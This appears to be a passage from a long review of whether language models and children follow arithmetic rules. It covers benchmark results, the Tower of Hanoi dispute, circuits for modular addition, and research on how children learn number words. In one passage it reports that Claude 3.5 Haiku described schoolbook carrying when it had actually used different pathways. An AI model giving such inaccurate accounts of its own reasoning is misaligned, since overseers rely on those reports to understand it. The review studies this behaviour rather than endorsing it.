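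A written record is more trustworthy in some tasks than in others. Barman and colleagues also asked 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, such as whether three points lie on one line, and stated the rule for deciding each one. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0 per cent correctly, and nearly all of those answers came with sound working. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4 per cent correctly but gave sound working for only 17.6 per cent of the questions. Its score is weak evidence that it used the rule, since guessing would get half of the questions right.

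In a further test, the researchers separated writing a formula from using it. They took 214 school word problems, including one about a woman who collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. For each problem, the model had to write the general formula, in this case (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to a new problem of the same form. The new problem for this example was about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the others for $17 each, which brings in $3,485.

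Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right when the new problems kept the original quantities, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits. Llama-3.1-70B continued to write the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time, but its score for applying formulas fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent. The formula seems to have helped little with large numbers. Over all 214 problems, Qwen3-32B scored 43.5 per cent when it used its own formula and 45.3 per cent when it solved the problem directly from the same labelled list of quantities.

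These failures are evidence about how well the models calculate as much as how well they abstract. A model that writes (a − b − c) × d and then multiplies two long numbers wrongly has still identified the right relationship between the quantities. Barman and colleagues published in 2026 but tested older open models, again with Qwen3's reasoning mode switched off.

### The dispute over long puzzles

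In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. A short recursive rule solves every case. The player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it.

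In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this and three other puzzles. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. Even with the full algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on the models' ability to follow logical steps, because following a known procedure should take much less work than finding one.

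Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised two objections to the tests. The first was that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the tests counted every such case as a failure. The second objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks exceeds a limit of 64,000 tokens. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long".

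In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings. In the Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move usually came early. With eight disks, it was at about move 40 of 255, long before the output could have reached its length limit, which answers the objection about a hard limit. Lawsen had already conceded that most models failed before reaching the limit, and suggested that they wrongly judged a full list of moves to be too long. That might explain why a model stops, but not why it makes an illegal move.

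Occasional slips can explain much of the collapse. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the number of disks. It will then solve the five-disk puzzle 73 per cent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8 per cent of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about three times in 100,000. Its success rate would collapse even though it was no worse at any single move. Supplying the algorithm would not help such a model if it was already using the correct one.

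Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so over a long answer they sometimes pick an unlikely one. When the researchers removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, it failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. Even its most probable next move was sometimes wrong, so randomness does not fully explain its mistakes. A constant error rate also fits poorly with the finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

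### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

The dispute depends on the difference between competence, what someone knows how to do, and performance, what they manage under limits such as memory and attention. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a test of performance alone. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. It did not have to make a plan, and it needed to know only the list and simple addition.

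If a model takes each step correctly with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, ten times as long. Two models can therefore look equally good on short tasks but perform very differently on long ones.

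Real models did worse than the formula predicts. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its accuracy on individual steps fell as it went on, and fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 steps. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the conversation. Even when it contained no mistakes, models did somewhat worse at step 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. The more false totals the researchers inserted, the more new mistakes the models made, because a language model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before.

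This effect disappeared in models that reasoned before answering. Reasoning also let them take many more steps at once. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably complete four steps in one reply, whereas its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The models could already follow the procedure, and reasoning let them keep it up for longer. The results count against treating a collapse at 15 steps as proof that a model lacks the rule. They do not show that GPT-5 could continue without limit, but no person could do that either.

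Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi by dividing up the work. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a language model handled one move and received only the information needed for that move, so it could not be misled by a long history. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same kind of division for the Tower of Hanoi and for a puzzle with jumping checkers.

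Meyerson and colleagues also had models vote on every move. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and discarded replies with signs of confusion, such as a faulty format. If a single reply is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, the system would have about a 34 per cent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves if it required a lead of three votes, and about a 99 per cent chance with a lead of four. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so it corrects slips but not a shared misunderstanding of the rule. Small models without a reasoning mode were good enough for the task.

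In this system, people had divided the task into steps and an ordinary program called a model again after each move, so the language models never had to continue the procedure themselves. Shintani's small network failed to continue the procedure in addition, because it could handle single columns but not repeat the method in a new one. The million correct moves therefore show that models can apply a rule reliably to one case at a time, and that a system containing them can apply it a million times in a row.

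### Writing and running a program

A model can also avoid slips by leaving the calculation to a computer. *AI-rithmetic* tested numbers of 1 to 100 digits, and most models without tools were already making a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short Python program and was almost always right. It went wrong only when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores without tools are not a reliable guide to what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026. When a model can run code, the length of the numbers has little effect on its accuracy, provided it can write a line of Python and copy digits accurately.

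Lawsen applied the same idea to the Tower of Hanoi. He asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the list of moves itself. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed on much smaller towers, mostly wrote correct programs, though he ran only a few trials. He concluded that they understood the algorithm and that the original test had measured their willingness to type out thousands of moves.

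Shojaee and colleagues reject tools for this purpose. They compare a model that uses them to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce a program from memory. This is a good objection to using the Tower of Hanoi, a standard programming exercise. A puzzle with an altered rule would be a better test, because the model would have to work out the program for itself.

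The comparison with the exam is less convincing as an argument about rule-following in general. A bookkeeper who adds a column with a spreadsheet still means addition by "plus", and nobody would say she was quadding because she didn't carry the digits herself, though she hasn't shown that she can add by hand. Similarly, when a model writes "a + b" in Python, it only has to recognise that the question calls for a sum and copy the numbers, because Python's developers have already written the procedure for carrying. It seems right to say that the model and the computer together carry out addition, while the model by itself follows another rule, roughly "for a long sum, write and run a program".

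An observer can tell which rule is in use more easily from a program than from any list of correct answers. A few readable lines cover numbers of every size, and if the program switched to answering 5 at some limit, the code would include that condition. Kripke's arguments about machines and their programs still apply, but a reader who accepts the usual meaning of the code doesn't have to guess from a finite set of sums how the program continues.

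The program does not determine what the model will do next time, because the model may write a different program or none at all. De Leeuw and colleagues doubt that language models understand enough to know when and how to use a calculator. A tester could examine this by secretly giving the model a faulty calculator that returns 5 for 68 + 57. If the model passes on the 5, it is relying blindly on the tool. If it rejects the 5 because it is smaller than either number, and works out the sum another way, it has something like the standby control that Pettit describes in people who add from habit.

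## Evidence from inside the networks

A network's parameters determine its answers as completely as code determines a program's output, but nobody wrote them to be read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the network's procedure from its parameters and the intermediate numbers it computes.

A network's procedure determines how it continues beyond the training range. A network that adds by columns and one that has stored every two-digit sum give the same answers for two-digit numbers, but the second has nothing stored for 241 + 320. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that networks generalise differently because their internal algorithms differ, so understanding how a network will handle new inputs requires studying those algorithms as well as test scores.

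### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood circuits (parts of a network that together perform a task) are in very small networks trained on addition modulo a prime number, where results wrap round at the prime as hours do at twelve. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

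The network turns each number into an angle. The method is easier to follow modulo 12, where each number lies 30° further round the circle than the one before. To add 10 and 3, the network starts with 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine. These are 0.5 and −0.87 for 300°, and 0 and 1 for 90°. It then combines them by the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(300° + 90°) = cos 300° · cos 90° − sin 300° · sin 90° = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

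sin(300° + 90°) = sin 300° · cos 90° + cos 300° · sin 90° = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The angle with cosine 0.87 and sine 0.5 is 30°, which is the position of 1. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

To choose its output, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(30° × (10 + 3 − c)), which is highest for the right answer. On one circle the right answer wins only narrowly, by 1 to 0.87. A second circle, on which each number lies 150° further round than the last, separates neighbouring answers much better:

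| Possible answer | Score, 30° circle | Score, 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The network trained by Nanda and colleagues used five circles. The loss rose sharply when the researchers deleted any one of the five from the output, but fell by 70 per cent when they deleted everything except the five, so the rest had been slightly harming performance.

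The rotation can add any two angles, but the network can only take numbers from 0 to 112, because each of those has its own input symbol with a learned angle. If an engineer added a symbol for 113, the circuit couldn't add it correctly until training gave that symbol an angle. There are also few enough sums to test them all, so researchers can find out which function this network computes without studying the circuit. The circuit does explain how a network that saw 30 per cent of the sums in training gets the others right.

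### Grokking

The networks trained by Nanda and colleagues began by memorising. They soon got every training sum right, but their accuracy on other sums stayed low. It rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues studied what led up to the apparently sudden jump by measuring how well the network did with only its five circles, and how badly it did on the training sums without them. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit formed and gradually produced more of the answers to the training sums, but results on other sums hardly changed. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in the next few thousand passes, when the network lost its memorised answers. The cause seems to be weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters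 during training, because the circuit works with smaller parameters than memorisation needs. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar did not grok.

The network therefore gave the same answers to the training sums at pass 1,400 and pass 14,000, but different answers to most other sums. At pass 9,000, a tester who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the network had merely memorised the training sums, although most of the circuit was already in place.

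### Clock and pizza

Networks can also generalise by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59. The kind with ordinary attention used the method described above, which the researchers call the clock. The other kind, whose attention was fixed to weight the two numbers equally, used a different method, which they call the pizza.

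The pizza method averages the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour circle, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15°, close to the centre. All pairs whose sum leaves remainder 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by doubling the angle, which gives 30°. The method fails for numbers opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10. The scores for an answer c, with w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, show the same weakness:

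clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 0 when a and b are opposite, and every answer then gets the same score.

This leads to a prediction that nobody would have made from the networks' answers. If an experimenter removes all but one circle, the pizza network should fail whenever the two numbers differ by certain amounts, and the clock network should not. When Zhong and colleagues ran this test, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza network got 32.8 per cent of all sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The weakness is hard to see in the intact network because each circle compensates at differences where others fail.

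Whether the two networks follow different algorithms depends on how closely one looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. (For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.)

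The mathematics researchers use to describe a network can even determine whether they find an algorithm in it. In networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime, earlier researchers found a jumble of every possible frequency and thought the method was harder to understand than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble disappears when each number is written as a power of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7, so the network can multiply by adding the exponents 2 and 3 on a circle. Researchers who fail to find a rule inside a network may therefore only have described the network in the wrong terms.

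### Rules of thumb in language models

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods are less tidy. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four such models, mainly Llama3-8B. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all answers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number, or to a number within some range. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and place it between a general algorithm and memorised answers.

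Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by switching off neurons in the model. They sorted the most important neurons by the pattern each responds to, which worked for 91 per cent of them. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. They also used the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons it depended on. Switching those off lowered accuracy far more than switching off equally many neurons with unrelated patterns. On average, more neurons fit the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, but they added less to the right answer's score. The researchers had suspected that the model goes wrong when too few neurons fit the problem.

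A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help produce a result of 1,165, so a model that does arithmetic only with such neurons needs new ones for every new range. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this. They used only numbers and results up to 1,000, which Llama3-8B handles as single tokens, and they warn that models that receive one digit at a time may work differently.

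Heuristics and algorithms are also less distinct than their names suggest. A rough range and a last digit can be enough to determine a number. For example, 158 is the only number from 150 to 159 that ends in 8. In 2025 Anthropic described a method like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out that it ends in 5. When someone asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is thus poor evidence of the method it used. The last-digit pathway could in principle work for numbers of any size, but the estimate must be accurate to within about ten, which is harder for larger numbers.

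Other studies have found the last digit represented in a different form. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), the internal numbers of the models GPT-J and Phi-2 contain strong repeating components, called Fourier features, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A component with period 10 has the same value for 8, 18 and 158, so it carries the last digit, and one with period 2 separates odd from even. All of these components have the same values for 8 and 158, so the model needs something else to determine the size of the answer. For models whose internals are not public, the study's only evidence is that their errors looked similar, which is much weaker.

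### What a probe can and cannot show

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to find the order in which information about a sum appears. Barman and colleagues used the same kind of probe to look for the last digit. The form of the expression became readable first, by about layer 14. The carries and the total followed at around layer 19, and the separate digits of the answer only after about layer 28. Yan takes this as a sign that the model computes sums rather than simply recalling them.

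The order makes simple recall less likely, but it does not show that the model carries when it adds. The two numbers and their total together determine every carry, so a probe may be able to read off carries that the model never used. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this problem using a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the network's internal numbers and compute the board position itself, even if the network had no representation of the board. To find out whether the network uses the information, an experimenter must change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes accordingly. Yan's study has no such intervention, so it gives little basis for predicting what the model will do with longer numbers.

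In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) used only models' answers to infer their method. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits. The models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95 per cent of the time, but some middle digits only about 10 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that the models use shortcuts that need few input digits. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on 7 × 8, and the leading digits of the two numbers nearly determine the first digit of the product, but the middle digits have no such shortcut. They conclude that the models learn a hierarchy of shortcuts rather than the algorithm of multiplication.

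The pattern fits that conclusion, but it would also fit a model that made mistakes while using the schoolbook method. In a product of two three-digit numbers, the last digit needs one multiplication and the hundreds digit needs three, plus carries, so errors would be more common in the middle digits too. An intervention could distinguish the two explanations. If the model finds the last digit by a shortcut, disrupting its information about the other digits should leave the last digit correct.

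### The addition module in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, intervened on Llama-3.1-8B as it did plain sums and answered questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does not go round a circle as the small networks do, although it represents the months on one. For months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, it uses largely the same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer.

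Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account of the same work from the company behind it, shows how the neurons divide the task. Llama represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which gives a remainder. To add 6 and 8, separate groups of neurons work out that:

- modulo 2, 0 + 0 gives 0
- modulo 5, 1 + 3 gives 4
- modulo 10, 6 + 8 gives 4

The numbers 4, 14, 24 and so on all fit these remainders, so the model needs larger circles, up to one that repeats every 100 numbers, to choose between them. Neighbouring numbers lie close together on the large circles, so the small ones help separate the right answer from its neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons for odd and even, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

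Switching off all 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. When the researchers copied internal numbers from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. They also copied numbers from questions that the model had got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, and this still produced the right sum 63 per cent of the time. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum, 30 in the October example, into a month.

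The transplants had an odd side effect. The model sometimes answered 114 where 14 was expected. The circles explain why. The numbers 14 and 114 leave the same remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so no set of circles up to 100 can distinguish them. A model with nothing else would compute

(a + b) mod 100

which agrees with addition until the sum reaches 100 and departs from it afterwards. This has the same form as the rule that Xu and colleagues found in their small networks, where the cut-off was 1,000. Llama does add plain numbers beyond 100, so it must represent the hundreds somewhere. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with longer periods, because with only the 28 running, most of the new mistakes came in sums of two large numbers. They noticed the echo before they explained it, so it isn't a successful prediction, but it does show how a mechanism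 can account for a cut-off. For numbers too long for a single token, their account makes no prediction at all.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the month questions to sums as high as 96, counting January as 1. These sums were still within the range the circles can represent. Llama was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it answered only 36.3 per cent of all the questions correctly. Someone who knew only about the addition module would not have expected this result, but might have if they also knew about the faulty conversion to months.

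After fine-tuning on sums up to 24, the model scored 71.9 per cent, with most of the improvement on those sums and the next cycle, from 25 to 36. Its circles also became more regular. If irregular circles had caused the mistakes, copying the regular ones into the original model should have corrected them, but this raised the score only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions with the largest differences between the two models' internal numbers recovered most of the improvement.

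Yet when Todd and colleagues trained a model only to make its circles regular, without rewarding right answers, it scored 73.3 per cent. The circles are evidently connected to the model's success, but the training must also have changed something that the published account leaves out. A researcher using that account to predict the effect of the transplant would have been wrong.

### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

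One way to measure how much an account of a network leaves out is to try to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention. The researchers used this knowledge to write programs that compute, from a network's parameters, a minimum accuracy guaranteed over all 16.8 million inputs.

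| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check each part of the mechanism separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the check | 70.2% | 2 million |

All three rows describe the same networks. The guarantee falls because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything the explanation doesn't cover. The parameters contain many small irregularities that look like noise and largely cancel out in practice. Unless a proof can show that they cancel, it must allow for all of them pushing towards a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle, and it gets worse in networks with more parts.

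Such proofs also help to settle disputes between explanations, a use that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms in networks that combine rearrangements of a set of objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had overlooked and turned each explanation into a proof. For rearrangements of five objects, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and the check ran three times as fast as trying every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. With this method, a guarantee based on a bad explanation is still true, but weak.

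Zhong and colleagues had tried all inputs to confirm that the neurons in the pizza networks double the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how the neurons do this. Each neuron in effect contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and the total area gives the doubled angle. From this, Yip and colleagues could calculate a limit on the error for all inputs without running the network on them.

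These proofs all concern finite lists of inputs, so a computer could in principle check every case. A proof for sums of any length would need a network that accepts them, and would have to show that errors do not build up no matter how many times the network repeats a step.

### Whether a circuit answers the quus question

Studying a circuit can rule out some of the sceptic's alternatives. If Llama computed Kripke's quus, which switches to answering 5 at 57, the switch would have to come from a separate size check outside the 28 neurons. A neuron with period 10 responds to 57 just as it does to 47 and 67, and nothing in the shorter circles distinguishes 57. Researchers can't rule out addition modulo 100 in the same way, because the circles found so far fit it perfectly. The internal evidence is still more useful in this case than a list of right answers, because testers can use it to choose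 which inputs to try next.

But going from "these neurons rotate angles" to "this network adds" idealises the network. Nanda and colleagues' description accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in their network's output scores. When they replaced those scores with the ones their formula predicts, the loss fell to about a fifth of what it had been, so their description fits a slightly better adder than the network they trained. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer Llama's answers, and for that reason Goodfire calls its story "compelling, but incomplete".

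Researchers treat whatever addition doesn't explain in the network as noise because they have already decided that the network is adding. A sceptic can reply that this remainder is part of the function the network really computes, much as Kripke argued that a machine's behaviour counts as a breakdown only relative to a program. She can add that the researchers chose the mathematics in which the circuit looks like addition. Sumio Watanabe, whom Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote, reaches a related conclusion from statistics. He thinks that inspecting the parameters of such a network cannot show whether it has learned what its designer intended, because a parameter has no unique role.

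Tests limit how researchers can describe a network. Describing the pizza network as a clock gives wrong predictions once an experimenter removes a circle, and a false account of a rearrangement network yields no useful proof. But these tests cannot distinguish between two accounts that agree on what a network does and would do under interference, and differ only over whether a leftover error is a mistake in adding or a correct value of some other function.

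## How children and adults extend rules to new cases

Psychologists cannot switch off the neurons a child uses to count, so they mostly infer the child's rule from what she does with numbers she hasn't yet learned. They disagree about how a child who understands a few number words comes to understand the rest, which is their version of the quus dispute.

### Twins who learn to count differently

According to a widely held view, children first learn the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" separately. They then notice that each word in the counting list stands for one more object than the word before, and infer that the pattern continues. The psychologist Susan Carey calls this step bootstrapping, because she thinks it gives children a concept of number they did not have before.

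Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who have both made this inference and can recite the number words up to "nine". Fran then learns ordinary counting, while a "diabolic parent" teaches Jan a list that returns to "none" after "nine".

| Cookies on the plate | Fran says | Jan says |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | three | three |
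| 9 | nine | nine |
| 10 | ten | none |
| 11 | eleven | one |
| 21 | twenty-one | one |

Jan moves to the next word in her list whenever someone adds a cookie, so she follows the inferred pattern as strictly as Fran does. But her system has only ten numbers, and even the first number comes after another one. Rips and colleagues conclude that the inference doesn't by itself give a child the natural numbers.

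Rips and colleagues distinguish this problem from Kripke's, which they say applies to both twins equally. Kripke's sceptic compares two functions that are each defined for every pair of numbers. When the twins make their inference, neither has heard of "ten" or of Jan's loop, so "the next word" means nothing to them after "nine". Three conditions would rule out Jan's system and others like it. The list must have a first word that never follows another, no two words may have the same next word, and every word must be reachable from the first. The mathematician Richard Dedekind used these axioms to define the natural numbers. Rips and colleagues say that a child who had worked them out would already have the concept of natural number and would not need the inference.

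Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that the story about Jan starts from the wrong premise. Rips and colleagues say only that "two" refers to "a property" of collections of two objects, and being two or twelve or twenty-two is such a property. If "two" means exactly two from the start, and each new word means exactly one more than the last, a child who makes the inference won't arrive at Jan's system. Her parent could still teach her that system, but she would have to change what she meant by "one". Margolis and Laurence add that a child can think about numbers without knowing the axioms of arithmetic, just as she can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O.

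In response, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, describe a loop in the number words that begins at "ten". Jan learns the usual words and meanings up to "nine". Her parent then tells her that the next word, "ten", also comes after "nineteen", and teaches her "eleven" to "nineteen". "Ten" therefore covers 10, 20, 30 and so on, and "eleven" covers 11, 21, 31 and so on. "One", "two" and "three" keep their exact meanings, and each word still refers to one more than the word before.

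A child who assumed that every number word names exactly one size would reject this lesson, because "ten" would have to name both ten and twenty. This assumption is natural but close to the second of the three conditions, so Margolis and Laurence would have to explain where the child gets it. It can't come from a general dislike of cycles, since children also learn cyclic lists such as the days of the week and the notes of the musical scale.

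Rips and colleagues quote an interview with a six-year-old who says that numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero. The child had heard that numbers go on and on, and took this to mean that you keep starting over. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, the child answered, "I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't." Telling a child that numbers never end can therefore leave open whether they keep increasing or repeat in a cycle, just as the examples do.

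### A learner that prefers short rules

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model of a child learning number words. It considers rules written as short programs and weighs each rule's simplicity against its fit to the examples, as in the calculation with priors over plus and quus above. The rule for ordinary counting has two parts:

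1. If there is one object, say "one".
2. Otherwise, set one object aside, count the rest, and say the next word.

For three objects, the learner sets aside one and then another, says "one" for the last, and moves forward one number word for each object set aside, reaching "three". A rule that cycles after five also has to check whether the count of the rest came to "five" and, if so, go back to "one". The check makes the rule longer, and the rule gives the wrong answer when someone says "six" about six cats, because it would call them "one".

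Piantadosi and colleagues generated examples in which each number word was as common as it is in recorded speech to young children, and they made some of the examples wrong. With few examples, the model selected a rule that covered only "one". It then added "two" and "three", and later jumped to the rule for the whole list. Children go through similar stages. When the researchers labelled the examples by the cycle of five instead, the model learned the cycle, so its design had not excluded cyclic rules.

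The model is an answer to the charge that bootstrapping must be circular, but which rule it selects depends on the operations it starts with. These include removing an object from a set and finding the next word, but not taking a remainder. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that their predictions would change if young children turned out to find remainders easy. When the model jumps to the full rule also depends on a penalty for rules that refer back to themselves. Without the penalty, it jumped soon after learning "one", much earlier than children do.

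The model is also given the list of words, so it can't explain how children learn that the next word is always a new one, which is where Jan goes wrong in the 2008 version of the story. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that a child who had found a new word 50 times would be surprised to meet an old one at the 51st step. This is plausible, though the same expectation would mislead a child who had heard all the months up to December.

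### Adding one more object

Psychologists use the unit task to find out when children know that adding one object means moving to the next number word. For example, an experimenter puts four toy fish in a bowl, tells the child that there are four, and adds another. The child then says whether there are now five or six. A child who guesses would be right half the time.

Barbara Sarnecka and Susan Carey, who introduced the task in 2008, found that only children who understood counting did better than chance with four and five objects. These children were right about two-thirds of the time. A child understands counting in this sense if she can count out any number of objects she is asked for, as far as she can count. Many younger children can recite the words to ten but give a random handful when asked for three. *How counting leads to children's first representations of exact, large numbers*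 supports the view that children implicitly grasp "one more, next word" at the same time as they come to understand counting.

Later results suggest that children take much longer to learn the general rule. Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, tested 100 children aged 4 to 7. Children were about five and a half or six before they could name the successor of every number in their own counting list and knew that every number has a successor. By then they had been counting objects accurately for roughly two years.

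Other children succeed earlier, but only with very small numbers. Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues (2021), in *Starting small*, gave the fish task to 76 children aged 2 to 4, with one to five fish in the bowl at the start. Children who understood counting were right 70 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance when the bowl started with five. The others scored 58 per cent overall, and their scores depended on which words they knew:

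| Children who did not yet understand counting | Correct |
|---|---|
| Starting number not yet known | 50% |
| Starting number known | 70% |
| Starting number and total both known | 85% |

In a second experiment, with 73 children, the researchers also asked which word comes after a given number. Children who did not yet understand counting answered only 30 per cent of these questions correctly. Some could tell that one fish added to two makes three but could not say what comes after "two". Schneider and colleagues infer that these children picture the enlarged set and recall its name, without using the counting list. The evidence is indirect, because the children had to produce a word in one task but only choose between two words in the other.

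Wege, Gilmore and Inglis, in *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function*, credit such children with a recursive understanding of how each number is built from the one before. They too found that children succeeded before understanding counting, and only within the numbers the children knew. A child who remembers three separate facts can give the same answers as one who applies a rule to three numbers, so scores on small numbers do little to settle the disagreement.

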